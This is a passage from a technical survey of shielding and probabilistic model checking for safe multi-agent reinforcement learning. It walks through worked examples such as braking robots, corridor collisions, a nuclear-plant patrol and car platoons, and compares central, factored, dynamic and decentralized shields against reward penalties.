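| Distance | Keep speed 3 | Brake to speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Blocked: leads to (1, 3) | Allowed: leads to (2, 2) |
| 5 | Blocked: leads to (2, 3) | Allowed: leads to (3, 2) |
| 6 | Blocked: leads to (3, 3) | Allowed: leads to (4, 2) |
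| 7 | Allowed: leads to (4, 3) | Allowed: leads to (5, 2) |

At distance 5, keeping speed 3 causes no immediate crash, so a filter that checks only one step ahead would allow it. But the robot would then be two cells from the obstacle, with no safe action available.

The word "surely" makes the rule very strict. Suppose the brakes occasionally fail and leave the speed unchanged for one step. The procedure then removes (1, 1), because the robot might fail to stop, then (2, 1), because a failure there leads to (1, 1), and continues until only the states with speed 0 remain. The shield then never lets the robot set off, even if the brakes fail only once in a billion attempts. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that this worst-case view can be too conservative, and recommend shields that limit the probability of failure for such cases.

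### Two robots in a corridor

The same computation works for a team. In the six-cell corridor of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, suppose blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4. Three of their nine joint actions are unsafe:

| | Orange goes left | Orange stays | Orange goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue goes left** | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| **Blue stays** | Collision in cell 3 | Safe | Safe |
| **Blue goes right** | Collision as they swap | Collision in cell 4 | Safe |

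The formula lists all three cases, but not the one where the robots are two cells apart and both step into the cell between them. The shield blocks that joint action too, because in the game it leads to a distance of zero, which the formula forbids.

Both robots in the corridor can stop immediately, so from any state in which they are in different cells, they can stay safe forever by standing still. The procedure therefore removes no states after the start, and looking one step ahead is enough, though it wasn't for the braking robot. Game solving matters more for heavy or fast machines, which need time to stop, than the usual grid examples suggest.

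ElSayed-Aly and colleagues build their abstraction from the distance between the robots, which has 11 possible values, instead of the 36 combinations of positions. This saves work, but the distance doesn't show whether a robot is at the wall. If blue is in cell 1, orange is in cell 2 and both go left, the wall stops blue and orange runs into blue. To prevent this, a shield based only on distance would have to stop neighbouring robots from moving in the same direction anywhere in the corridor, which raises the number of blocked joint actions from three to five out of nine. With exact positions, the shield would block only 42 of the 270 joint actions available to robots in different cells, or about one in six.

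### Correcting a joint action

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. The first option is awkward for a team. In the table above, each of blue's three actions is safe with at least one of orange's, and vice versa, so neither robot's list can exclude any action until the other robot has chosen. The central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues checks the joint action after all the robots have chosen. This requires a fast, reliable connection to every robot at every step, which a team that executes its policies separately may not have.

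If the joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. For example, if blue chooses to stay and orange chooses to go left, the shield makes orange stay too and doesn't change blue's action. It also gives orange a punishment of −1, in addition to the normal reward for what actually happened.

This rule doesn't always settle which agent has to change. The shield could also have sent orange to the right, or sent blue to the left out of orange's way. Each of these corrections changes one action, but the last would punish blue for a conflict that orange could equally well have avoided. Such ties raise the same credit assignment problem as the collision penalties discussed earlier, although here a bad choice can't cause a crash. The rule can also produce odd manoeuvres. If the robots try to swap places, stopping both would change two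 actions, while turning one round changes only one, so the shield makes one robot back away and lets the other advance.

Punishing a robot for choosing unsafe actions can also make it perform worse. Alshiekh and colleagues had a single robot cross a 15-by-9 grid while another agent circled the centre. The shielded robot found the best route only when it could submit a ranked list of three actions and was not punished for the unsafe ones. Otherwise, it settled for a worse route. On a smaller grid, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions also earned less reward than a shielded one.

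### Why the team is safe while it learns

Every state in W has at least one joint action whose possible outcomes are all in W, because the procedure removed every state without one. The shield allows only these actions, so if the team starts in W, every later state is also in W. W contains no unsafe states, so the team never reaches one.

The safety proof holds whatever policies the agents follow, even if they act at random at the start of training or all change their policies at once. The non-stationarity that causes so much trouble for penalties therefore doesn't affect the guarantee. The proof does assume that the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do, and that the shield can correct every action before it takes effect.

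It also assumes that the shield stays on after training. An agent punished for choosing unsafe actions learns to avoid them without ever carrying one out, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that its final policy is not guaranteed to be free of them. They also consider giving the agent the ordinary reward for the replacement action. The agent may then keep choosing the unsafe action indefinitely, because it receives the reward for the safe action that replaces it. Removing the shield would be dangerous because the agent could then carry out the unsafe action.

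The same safety proof would hold for a shield that made every agent stand still, so Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that theirs interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, they construct an environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove. A designer who finds the shield too restrictive therefore has to refine the abstraction or relax the specification, because no shield built from the same two inputs can safely allow more actions.

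For a single agent, the agent and the shield together form another ordinary learning problem, so any algorithm that converges without a shield also converges with one, as long as the replacement rule stays fixed. Goodall and colleagues add that the best policy for this new problem is also the best of all policies that are certain to be safe. MARL algorithms generally lack a convergence guarantee even without a shield, so a shielded team may still learn to do its job badly, although it can't crash.

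### How the cost grows

In the corridor, each robot can be in one of six cells and has three actions. To use exact positions, a program has to consider 6ⁿ × 3ⁿ = 18ⁿ cases for n robots:

| Robots | Position combinations | Joint actions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 9 | 324 |
| 3 | 216 | 27 | 5,832 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 243 | 1,889,568 |

A computer can easily handle two million cases, but most warehouses have more than six cells. On a map with 100 free cells and five actions per robot, each additional robot multiplies the number of cases by 500. Two robots give 250,000 cases, three give 125 million, and four give 62.5 billion.

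ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed each shield in their experiments in less than two minutes, using Slugs, a solver for such games, on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. But on their four grid maps, they could not compute a central shield for more than two agents, and their tests with four agents relied on several smaller shields.

I think this result weakens the complaint that the field ignored synthesis. The paper that introduced shields to MARL showed that its most straightforward method scaled only to two robots on small maps, so someone with a fleet of ten robots in 2021 had a good reason to keep tuning reward penalties.

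Better abstractions make it possible to compute shields for larger environments. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Five robots on the 100-cell map have ten billion combinations of positions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits a model into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel, which saves time when the problem divides neatly.

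Using a shield can also take a lot of computation. For a finite model, the shield can be a table of safe actions, and looking one up takes almost no time. Continuous inputs such as exact distances don't fit into a finite table. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured the overhead of a shield for continuous inputs on five trained agents that each had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Calling the shield at every step added an overhead of 31 to 40 times, although it overrode only about 5% to 11% of the actions.

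The shield can run less often if a neural network verifier identifies in advance the situations where the trained policy is provably safe. The shield then runs only in the other situations. This works only for a finished policy, because further training could invalidate the proof.

Corsi and colleagues also give a good reason not to drop the shield altogether. The five agents were the best of more than 250, and none collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found situations in which each would choose an unsafe action.

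### Tools for building shields

Researchers introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which respond continuously to their surroundings, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to learning agents in 2017. Methods for multi-agent planning followed in 2019, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shields to MARL in 2021. Könighofer and colleagues note that shielding fits within supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller disables some actions of a lower-level one.

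Software that people outside formal methods could use took longer. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (June 2026) wrote that shielding had still "seen limited application" in the field, mainly because convenient tools were lacking. They knew of only one tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, their own program Tempest. Most people who train agents work in Python, but Tempest ran from the command line, so users had to write their own code to connect the two. They also had to describe the environment in PRISM's modelling language, which few of them knew.

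Their new library, TempestPy, handles the connection. The user supplies a PRISM model, a safety property and the highest acceptable risk, which is zero for an absolute guarantee. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. During training, it either hides actions whose risk exceeds the limit or replaces them after the agent has chosen them. The user also has to write a short function that maps the agent's observations to model states. A mistake in it would make the shield check actions against the wrong state, so the function needs as much care as the model.

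The software automatically generates the PRISM model for a family of small grid worlds called MiniGridSafe. In one of these worlds, an agent must reach a goal while another agent patrols the area. The first agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 if the other catches it. Over five runs, a shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the patrolling agent, while an unshielded one never learned to avoid it.

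Penalties did better in an experiment by Könighofer and colleagues. A delivery drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone, which the shield's model represented as actively trying to hit it. The unshielded drone, trained with a negative reward for collisions, eventually learned to avoid them and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. But it took far longer to learn and crashed many times along the way. Both drawbacks may be acceptable when training in a simulator.

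Neither experiment involved a team of learners, and TempestPy doesn't yet offer much for teams. It stores every state of the model individually, so it can handle only small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer list a more compact representation as future work, along with automatically built models for PettingZoo, a widely used collection of multi-agent environments. For now, the designer of a team has to write the model by hand and keep it small enough to solve.

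## Computing a team policy under limits on risk

If a robot's brakes can fail, a shield that permits only actions certain to be safe will never let the robot set off. The robot's owner may prefer a limit on risk, such as a collision probability of at most 1% per trip. Computing a policy that meets this limit requires the probability of each outcome, which the safety game does not include.

### How a model checker finds a policy

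Suppose a robot has to cross a wet floor. If it goes now, it gets across with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls. If it waits a minute, the floor dries with probability 0.5. On a dry floor, it gets across with probability 0.99.

A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can find the best policy by value iteration. It gives the goal a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0. It then repeatedly replaces the value of each state s other than the goal with the best that any action a can achieve:

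x(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

| Round | Dry floor | Wet floor, cross now | Wet floor, wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.9675 |
| Eventually | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The best policy is to wait until the floor is dry and then cross. If the specification is P≥0.98 [F across], the tool returns this policy. If it is P≥0.995 [F across], the tool reports that no policy can meet it, so the designer can buy better wheels before training anything. When a team trained with penalties fails to meet a limit, the designer can't tell whether no policy can meet it or the team hasn't learned one that does.

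A specification can also set several limits at once. *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016) gives the example of a long-run average profit of at least 5 with average fuel use of at most 10. Meeting several limits may require a policy that makes random choices. In the earlier example with a risky policy A and a safe policy B, a model checker could compute directly that the team should use A one third of the time, whereas the Lagrange multiplier method kept switching between the two.

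For a team with a central controller, the same computation works with joint actions in place of single actions. One robot's move can then depend on where all the others are, so the robots need to share their positions while they follow the policy.

### Agents with other aims

Some agents may be outside the designer's control, such as a forklift with a human driver. A stochastic game represents them as separate players, and PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, can solve such games. Parker's *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* explains that the simplest kind is turn-based, with one player choosing in each state. Value iteration then takes the maximum over actions in states where the team chooses and the minimum in states where its opponents choose. The query ⟨⟨blue, orange⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F goal] returns the highest probability of reaching the goal that blue and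 orange can guarantee together, whatever the other players do.

Turn-based models can give the wrong answer when agents act simultaneously. Suppose a robot and a forklift each choose one of two aisles and collide if they choose the same one. If the model has the robot choose first, a hostile forklift can always follow it, so the robot can't guarantee any chance of staying safe. If the forklift chooses first, the robot can always take the other aisle. When they choose at the same moment, the robot can guarantee a 50% chance of staying safe by picking an aisle at random. PRISM-games handles simultaneous choices with concurrent stochastic games, another name for Markov games. In each round of value iteration, it uses linear programming to solve a small table of joint actions for every state.

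Assuming worst-case behavior from forklift drivers may be too cautious, because they rarely try to hit robots. PRISM-games can instead look for a Nash equilibrium, including one with the highest total score. It can also compute a correlated equilibrium, in which each agent's action depends on a public random signal. At the doorway, the signal could be a traffic light that lets blue go first half the time and orange the other half. The robots never collide, each earns 5 on average, and neither gains by disobeying the light. Parker notes that correlated equilibria take less computation and can be fairer.

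However, an equilibrium protects the team only if the other agents follow their equilibrium strategies. A coalition query like the one above does not assume this, so it is better for safety requirements that involve unknown agents.

Model checking can also help people who design rewards. Parker describes how it revealed a weakness in an energy management protocol that arose when some participants acted selfishly. A simple incentive scheme helped to fix the weakness.

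The main limitation is scale. Compact representations help with large turn-based games, but Parker says it is unclear how to adapt them to concurrent ones. Researchers have also done much less work on stochastic games in which agents, like most robots, see only part of the situation. The policies the tools return are hard for people to understand because they lack the structure a human designer would give them.

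### The nuclear-plant patrol

Riley and colleagues used PRISM to plan for their two patrol robots and then let the robots learn within the plan. The robots have to visit each of six rooms three times, and room 4 is highly radioactive. The risk of damage depends on how a robot enters and leaves it:

| Enters from | Leaves by | Seconds in the room | Risk of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway A | Hallway A | 30 | 0.03 |
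| Hallway A | Hallway D | 34 | 0.04 |
| Hallway D | Hallway A | 34 | 0.04 |
| Hallway D | Hallway D | 46 | 0.07 |

The specification limits the total risk to 0.20. The risks of three visits add up to 0.09 by the best route and 0.21 by the worst, which is over the limit. But if each visit by the worst route carries an independent 7% chance of damage, the chance of any damage in three visits is 1 − 0.93³, or about 0.196, which is within the limit. Whether the worst route meets the specification therefore depends on whether the model adds the risks or combines them as probabilities.

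Adding the risks is cautious because the sum is never lower than the probability of at least one damaging visit. In his thesis, Riley also adds the risks and calls the total a probability, which is only approximately right.

This limit mainly prevents extra visits. It rules out very little when there are exactly three visits, since even two by the worst route and one by a middling route add up to 0.18.

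The limit also seems to miss part of what the designers wanted, which was for the robots to share the visits so that neither spent too long in the radiation. But they report the combined risk for both robots, which is the same whether one robot makes all three visits or they share them. A separate limit for each robot would have expressed the requirement better.

In the code that Riley and colleagues print, every move succeeds with probability 1, so the model is simpler than the term "probabilistic" suggests. Radiation never damages a robot and only adds to a running total. A fixed list of moves therefore finishes with probability 0 or 1, and the requirement of at least 0.8 just means that the plan has to work.

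If PRISM had found no policy within the limits, the designers would have had to revise the limits or the model. The plan gave each robot two rooms of its own and left two for them to share. Both robots then trained by Q-learning in a more detailed simulator, but could choose only moves that fitted the plan. The researchers compared them with a pair that trained for the same 200 episodes without a plan:

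| | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting every room three times | Reliable only after more than 150 episodes | Learned sooner |
| Battery | One robot often ran flat; the final policy broke the limit | Above the limit from very early on |
| Radiation | Over the limit during training; the final policy had the lowest possible risk | Steady and within the limit, but not the lowest possible |

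The final policy without the plan only partly supports the critics of reward design. It completed the patrol with a radiation risk of 0.09, lower than that of the team with the plan, and failed to meet only the battery limit.

### Was the comparison fair?

The reward gave the robots points for reaching a room, more the longer the room had gone unvisited, and extra points for moves that used little battery. Riley and colleagues mention no penalty for radiation, so the excess radiation during training is little evidence of whether a penalty would have worked.

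The battery result is better evidence, since the reward did cover battery use. But the discount factor was 0.7, which gives later costs very little weight. If the robots split the 18 visits evenly, each makes about nine, and a cost nine moves ahead counts for only 4% of its full value. The specification limits battery use over the whole patrol, so the learners' objective was quite different from the specification's. A discount factor closer to 1 or a larger reward for saving battery might have fixed this.

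Both pairs also explored half the time during training, which is much riskier for robots that can go anywhere than for robots limited to a short list of approved moves.

The plan enforced safety, but like the rule that blue has priority at the doorway, it also solved much of the coordination problem, because it decided who visited which room. Testing a team that received only the room assignments, without the limits on risk, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the division of labour.

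### Larger patrols

Riley's thesis extends the method, which he calls assured MARL, to larger maps and other tasks. One patrol map has eight points, two of them in a radioactive area, and a risk limit of 10%. Another has eleven points and three robots, two light and efficient and one heavy but better shielded. The other tasks are collecting flags in a building with security cameras, and search and rescue on unstable ground. Riley reports that the method produced policies that met the safety and task requirements in all three kinds of task.

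The thesis also includes a baseline with a radiation penalty. In each of five runs, two robots trained for 300 episodes on the map with eight points. They became good at saving battery, but their radiation risk varied erratically and still exceeded the limit late in training.

This is a better test of rewards than the first patrol, but the penalty was badly designed. A robot lost reward only when radiation damaged it, which the simulator decided at random. If a visit has a 3% risk of damage, the robot gets no penalty 97% of the time, so it has to learn from rare events, the problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described. The designers knew the risk of each visit, so they could have given the robot 3% of the penalty on every such visit. The average penalty would have been the same, with much less noise.

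Riley states that the method gives no assurance if the information about the environment is wrong, and that the team needs enough time to learn the task. He tested it only on navigation. Two extensions deal with changes to the environment. One lets the robots keep what they have learned wherever the old and new plans agree after someone corrects the model. The other lets them watch for new hazards while they work and revise the plan, but only for hazards they can perceive.

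A human expert also has to translate the abstract plan into the detailed environment by removing the moves that the plan doesn't allow. PRISM's proof doesn't cover this step.

### Proving that the abstraction is faithful

In *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) present a program that builds the abstract model automatically, and they prove that the abstract and detailed models satisfy the same requirements.

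The program starts by grouping all states that have the same labels, such as "agent 1 is in room B and flag C is gone". It then looks for a group in which one state has a move that another state can't match, even by taking several steps inside the group first. It splits each such group until no group needs splitting, and then each group becomes one abstract state. The relation between the two models is called a stutter bisimulation, because many steps in the detailed model can correspond to one step in the abstract model.

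For the same reason, the proof excludes formulas that count steps. It covers "agent 1 is caught with probability below 0.15" but not "agent 1 reaches the exit within 50 steps", because the abstract model doesn't record how many steps a move takes.

Strictly, the proof also requires agents to complete their abstract moves at the same time. This makes learning difficult, so El Mqirmi and colleagues let each agent finish in its own time during training. They prove that requirements about a single agent still carry over, as do some about the whole team. However, robots can still collide. If the plan has two robots swap rooms in one abstract move, one may arrive before the other has left, so they briefly share a room although the plan never puts them together.

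In their test, three agents collect six flags while avoiding cameras, which makes about 820 million detailed states. The researchers didn't have the model checker synthesise a plan. They generated 1,000 abstract plans and checked each one, using the worst detection probabilities for the safety limits and the best ones for the task requirements. Only one plan passed. The agents then learned the detailed movements with a shield that blocked any departure from the plan, and the researchers switched the shield off for the final test. They trained two other teams for comparison:

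| | Caught: agents 1, 2 and 3 | All reach the exit | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Below 15%, 30% and 30% | At least 80% | At least 7 |
| Plan and shield | 0%, 11.8%, 5.2% | 83.8% | 7.7 |
| Plan and a penalty of 1 for leaving it | 0%, 12.6%, 5.3% | 82.9% | 7.6 |
| No plan | 11.7%, 0.2%, 4.7% | 0% | 5.3 |

The team trained with a penalty met every requirement in the table and did almost as well as the shielded team. Once a model checker had verified a plan, an ordinary penalty was enough to teach the agents to follow it.

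The shield made more difference during training. Without it, the agents reached a forbidden state in 61% of episodes. This figure exaggerates the danger, because a forbidden state is one outside the plan, and an agent can enter one without being caught. Agents that moved at random give a clearer comparison. Without the shield, the cameras caught each of them about half the time. With it, the cameras never caught agent 1, and they caught agent 2 about 10% of the time and agent 3 about 7%.

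The team without a plan also stayed within the limits on being caught, but mainly because it didn't try to collect all the flags. Agent 2 never reached the exit.

The program needs the detailed game as its input, so the designer must still supply a model but doesn't have to simplify it. El Mqirmi and colleagues list a more efficient version as future work.

### Shields that allow some risk

A shield can also work with probabilities directly. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute the risk of each action, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows an action if

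δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain.

They tested this on the game Pac-Man and on a simulated warehouse, with one learning agent among others whose behaviour they had modelled from observations. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, because errors in the model add up over time. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither version won a game, though the shielded agent scored much higher. In the warehouse, the shield raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. The unshielded agents could learn from a penalty of 500 points for every collision or capture.

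But the shield doesn't limit the total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an example. Suppose a robot meets two optional shortcuts and then an unavoidable hazard, each with a 10% chance of a crash, and the limit for the whole trip is 20%. If the robot takes only one shortcut, its total risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. At each shortcut, the shield compares this 19% with the 10% risk of skipping it, and with δ = 0.5 it allows both shortcuts. A robot that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, which is above the limit.

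A fixed 20% limit on the risk of each action would fail in the same way. A risk limit above zero in a tool like TempestPy doesn't necessarily limit the risk of the whole trip.

### Why no shield is perfect

Heck and colleagues prove that this problem has no perfect solution. Suppose a robot enters the left or the right aisle with equal probability, and in either aisle it can drive safely or recklessly. Reckless driving always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. The robot meets this limit if it is reckless in only one aisle, whichever one that is, but it always crashes if it is reckless in both.

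When a robot starts to drive recklessly in the left aisle, the shield can't determine how it would have driven in the right one. Blocking the robot may interfere with a policy that meets the limit on crash probability, but allowing recklessness in both aisles will let some robots break the limit. This problem doesn't arise for a shield that enforces "never crash", but for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small model in which every shield either lets some unsafe policy through or interferes with a safe one.

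The shield can still guarantee safety by fixing in advance where it allows risk, for example only in the left aisle. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step. They start with one that allows only the safest actions, record the actions the agent tries, and allow each one if the worst case stays within the limit. The shield can be built this way while the agent is working, but it must update only between episodes. An update during an episode could allow risky actions in whichever aisle the robot had entered.

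Their experiments used an agent that ignored safety. The table gives its probability of failure and, in brackets, the share of its actions that each shield allowed:

| Task and limit | No shield | Only the safest actions | Each action checked separately | New shield, built during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (nearly all) | 1.0% (79%) |
| Small drone map, 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (nearly all) | 16.0% (54%) |
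| Large drone map, 5% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 0% (16%) | 5.0% (25%) |

The shield in the fourth column limits how much an action may increase the risk, rather than using Jansen and colleagues' ratio. The safest policy in these tasks has no risk, so the ratio rule would block every risky action. A shield that limits the increase in risk is hard to tune, since in these results it either did nothing or blocked as much as the strictest shield.

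Heck and colleagues also trained a "timid" agent, whose reward favoured safe choices. Without a shield, it met the 5% limit on both drone maps. On the large map it failed 1.6% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the agent that ignored safety. In power management, it failed 6.3% of the time, so it still needed a shield to meet the 1% limit. The new shield allowed about 98% of the agent's actions.

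The new shields require a complete model with known probabilities, and Heck and colleagues tested them on one agent at a time. Their largest model had about 87,000 states, fewer than the 147,456 combinations in the simplified patrol with two robots and six rooms.

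## Giving each agent its own shield

A central shield needs every robot's chosen action before any of them moves, so it doesn't work for robots that can't communicate. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives two reasons why copying the central shield onto every robot doesn't solve this.

Giving each agent its own copy of a shield is difficult for two reasons. The safety of an action often depends on what a teammate chooses in the same step. The shield also has a memory, which may depend on actions that an agent can't observe. Suppose several agents each control a valve, and each can see how much water flows through every pipe but not whether the other valves are open. A pipe without water may have a closed valve, or an open one through which nothing happens to flow. If the shield's next state depends on whether that valve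 is open, the agents' copies can end up in different states.

Every combination of actions that separate shields allow must therefore be safe, and each agent must be able to update its own shield from what it observes. Melcer and colleagues call shields that meet both conditions Cartesian and unambiguous.

### What division costs

At the doorway, a central shield rules out only the joint action in which both robots go. Separate shields can't express "at most one robot goes". If each shield allows only what is safe whatever the other robot does, each allows only "wait", and neither robot ever gets through.

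A promise from orange to wait fixes this, because blue's shield can then let blue go. Orange's own shield enforces the promise by blocking "go", so the promise holds even while orange is still choosing actions at random.

The team loses the option of letting orange go first, and this loss grows with the number of robots. With ten robots at the doorway, a central shield allows eleven joint actions, since any one robot can go or none can. Separate shields allow at most two, because they can leave only one robot free to go. If two were free, both might go at once. A promise that varies with time, such as "orange waits during odd-numbered minutes", could give every robot a turn if their clocks are synchronized.

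### A shield for each region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map among several shields, which they call factored shields. Each one covers whichever robots are in its region at the moment. In the six-cell corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and the other covers cells 4 to 6. Each step has three phases:

1. The program assigns every robot to the shield for its region. If a robot wants to cross a border, the program turns its move into a request to leave one region and a request to join the next.
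2. Each shield checks the joint action of the robots assigned to it and replaces unsafe actions.
3. The program compares the results. A robot crosses only if both shields approve, and otherwise takes a default action such as staying put.

Suppose blue stays in cell 3 while orange tries to enter it from cell 4. The left shield blocks the move, so orange has to stay in cell 4, although the right shield would have let it leave. Another robot that moved into cell 4 in the same step would hit orange, so the right shield keeps other robots out of cell 4 until orange has left.

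The size of each shield depends on the size of its region and on how many robots the region can hold at once. With two robots and a three-by-three block of cells, each robot is either in one of the nine cells or outside the block, which gives 100 combinations however large the warehouse is. This let ElSayed-Aly and colleagues shield four agents, while their central shield could handle only two. But as Brorholt and colleagues point out, the method saves little if many agents have to meet in one place.

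The designer also has to draw the regions by hand. Factored shields reduce the computation, but they still need the robots' choices at every step, so a team that can't communicate can't use them.

### Shields that merge and split

Borders slow traffic down because robots driving nose to tail can't all cross in the same step. Each shield has to allow for the robot in front being refused entry. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the fixed borders. Their program groups robots that are close together and computes a shield for each group while the team is running. It merges shields when groups meet and splits them when robots move apart.

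To make this fast enough, the program considers only the states that the group can reach in the next k steps. Xiao and colleagues state that the team is safe at every step, but Brorholt and colleagues point out that a limited lookahead doesn't guarantee this. For example, at distance 6 and speed 3, the braking robot from earlier can keep its speed and reach distance 3, then brake to speed 2 and reach distance 1. It has not crashed within two steps, so a shield with k = 2 would allow the first move. But on the third step it hits the obstacle however hard it brakes.

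For this robot, looking three steps ahead at every step would be enough. In general, k must be at least the number of steps the machines need to escape danger, and someone has to work out that number. The published proof shows that each shield protects the team while it is in use, but not that the next shield will start from a state where a safe action still exists.

The method did well in tests. Four robots on grid maps had no collisions and reached their goals in fewer steps than with factored shields. In a continuous world where agents had to spread out to different landmarks, the results at the end of training were:

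| Agents | Collisions with a penalty | Collisions with dynamic shields |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 38.2 | 0 |

These figures are averages over ten test runs, for teams trained with MADDPG. The shielded teams also earned more reward. For these tests, Xiao and colleagues gave the program the correct model and the agents a brake. In another test, they removed the brake and had a neural network learn the model from 300,000 practice runs. The proportion of safe steps stayed above 90%, which was higher than for the unshielded teams, but even at 99% a team would have a collision about once every hundred steps.

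Dynamic shields also need communication, since a merged shield checks the joint action of its whole group. If all the robots gather in one spot, the program has to compute a central shield for all of them at run time. Xiao and colleagues did not analyse how long that could take.

### Splitting a central shield

Melcer and colleagues' method needs no communication between agents while they act. It converts a central shield into a separate list of permitted actions for each agent. For each situation, it picks one safe joint action and puts each agent's part on that agent's list. It then tries adding other actions one at a time, keeping each only if every combination of listed actions is still safe and every agent can still tell what state the shield will be in next.

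In the corridor, with blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, six of the nine joint actions are safe. How many survive the split depends on the joint action that the program starts from:

| Starting joint action | Blue may | Orange may | Joint actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | Go left or stay | Stay or go right | 4 |
| Both go right | Do anything | Only go right | 3 |
| Both go left | Only go left | Do anything | 3 |

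In the last two rows, one robot has right of way and the other must move out of its path. At the doorway, a program that starts with both robots waiting and checks blue first will allow blue to go and then block orange, so blue gets priority even though no one wrote that rule.

The program can always find a set of shields, because in the worst case it can allow each agent only one action. Melcer and colleagues prove that the resulting shields are as safe as the central one. If the central shield was already Cartesian and unambiguous, no other separate shields could allow strictly more. In their experiments, teams performed about as well with split shields as with the central one. A poster by Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation on grid maps, including a task in which the agents have momentum, while teams without a shield had thousands during training.

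The method requires computing the central shield first, so it works only for teams small enough for that to be feasible. It also assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant facts, such as their relative positions.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute a small shield for each agent instead of building the central shield. Each shield uses only what its agent can observe. In the platoon, a car's shield must keep the gap to the car ahead within set limits without information about the car behind.

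No such shield exists for a car that has another car behind it. The car behind could ram it, and a damaged car can no longer control the gap in front. Observing the gap behind wouldn't help, because the car can't make the one behind it brake. So Brorholt and colleagues compute its shield on the assumption that the car behind won't hit it, an assumption human drivers also make. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. That shield guarantees that the last car won't hit the car in front, which lets the program compute the next shield, and so on up the line.

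This is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which computer scientists have long used to prove large programs correct piece by piece. For each car, the program removes from the model every move that would break an earlier guarantee and everything the car can't observe, then solves the usual safety game on what remains.

The order prevents circular arguments. Suppose blue's shield lets it go through the doorway on the assumption that orange waits, while orange's shield lets it go on the assumption that blue waits. Each shield is correct if its assumption holds, but together they allow a crash. If the order is fixed and orange comes first, the proof that orange waits can't rely on any assumption about blue.

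Computing a separate shield for each agent is much faster than computing one central shield. Brorholt and colleagues first tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled by agents. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete and on pace to take more than 400 hours. They then shrank the problem by lowering the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50. At that size, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds.

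Computing a shield for one car over the full range of gaps took 6.5 seconds. All nine controlled cars in the ten-car platoon follow the same rule and observe the same kinds of things, so they all used copies of that shield. A longer platoon would need no further computation. For teams with this kind of structure, the growth in computation that made shields impractical for a large fleet in 2021 was no longer an obstacle by 2024.

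The chemical plant's specification requires only that units 9 and 10 never run dry. But unit 9 can't guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier delivers less than its customers may demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit to guarantee that it would not run dry, and the shields took less than a second to compute. These extra guarantees may rule out some cheap, safe ways of running the plant.

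People have to write these promises, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art". In both of their examples, the promises were fairly obvious from the specification. Robots that meet from all directions in a warehouse have no natural front-to-back order, so the designer would have to invent an order, for instance by numbering the robots.

### Contracts without an order

Adalat and colleagues remove the need for an order. Their June 2026 method uses a *contract*, a set of promises with one for each agent, which together imply the safety requirement of the team. Each promise is a safety formula in LTL. The program goes through a long list of candidate contracts and tests each one before training:

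1. It checks that the promises together imply the team's requirement.
2. It builds a monitor for each promise and combines all the monitors with the model.
3. It computes a winning region, much as for a central shield, but with a stricter rule. A state stays in the region only if each agent can have its own list of actions such that every combination of listed actions surely leads back into the region.
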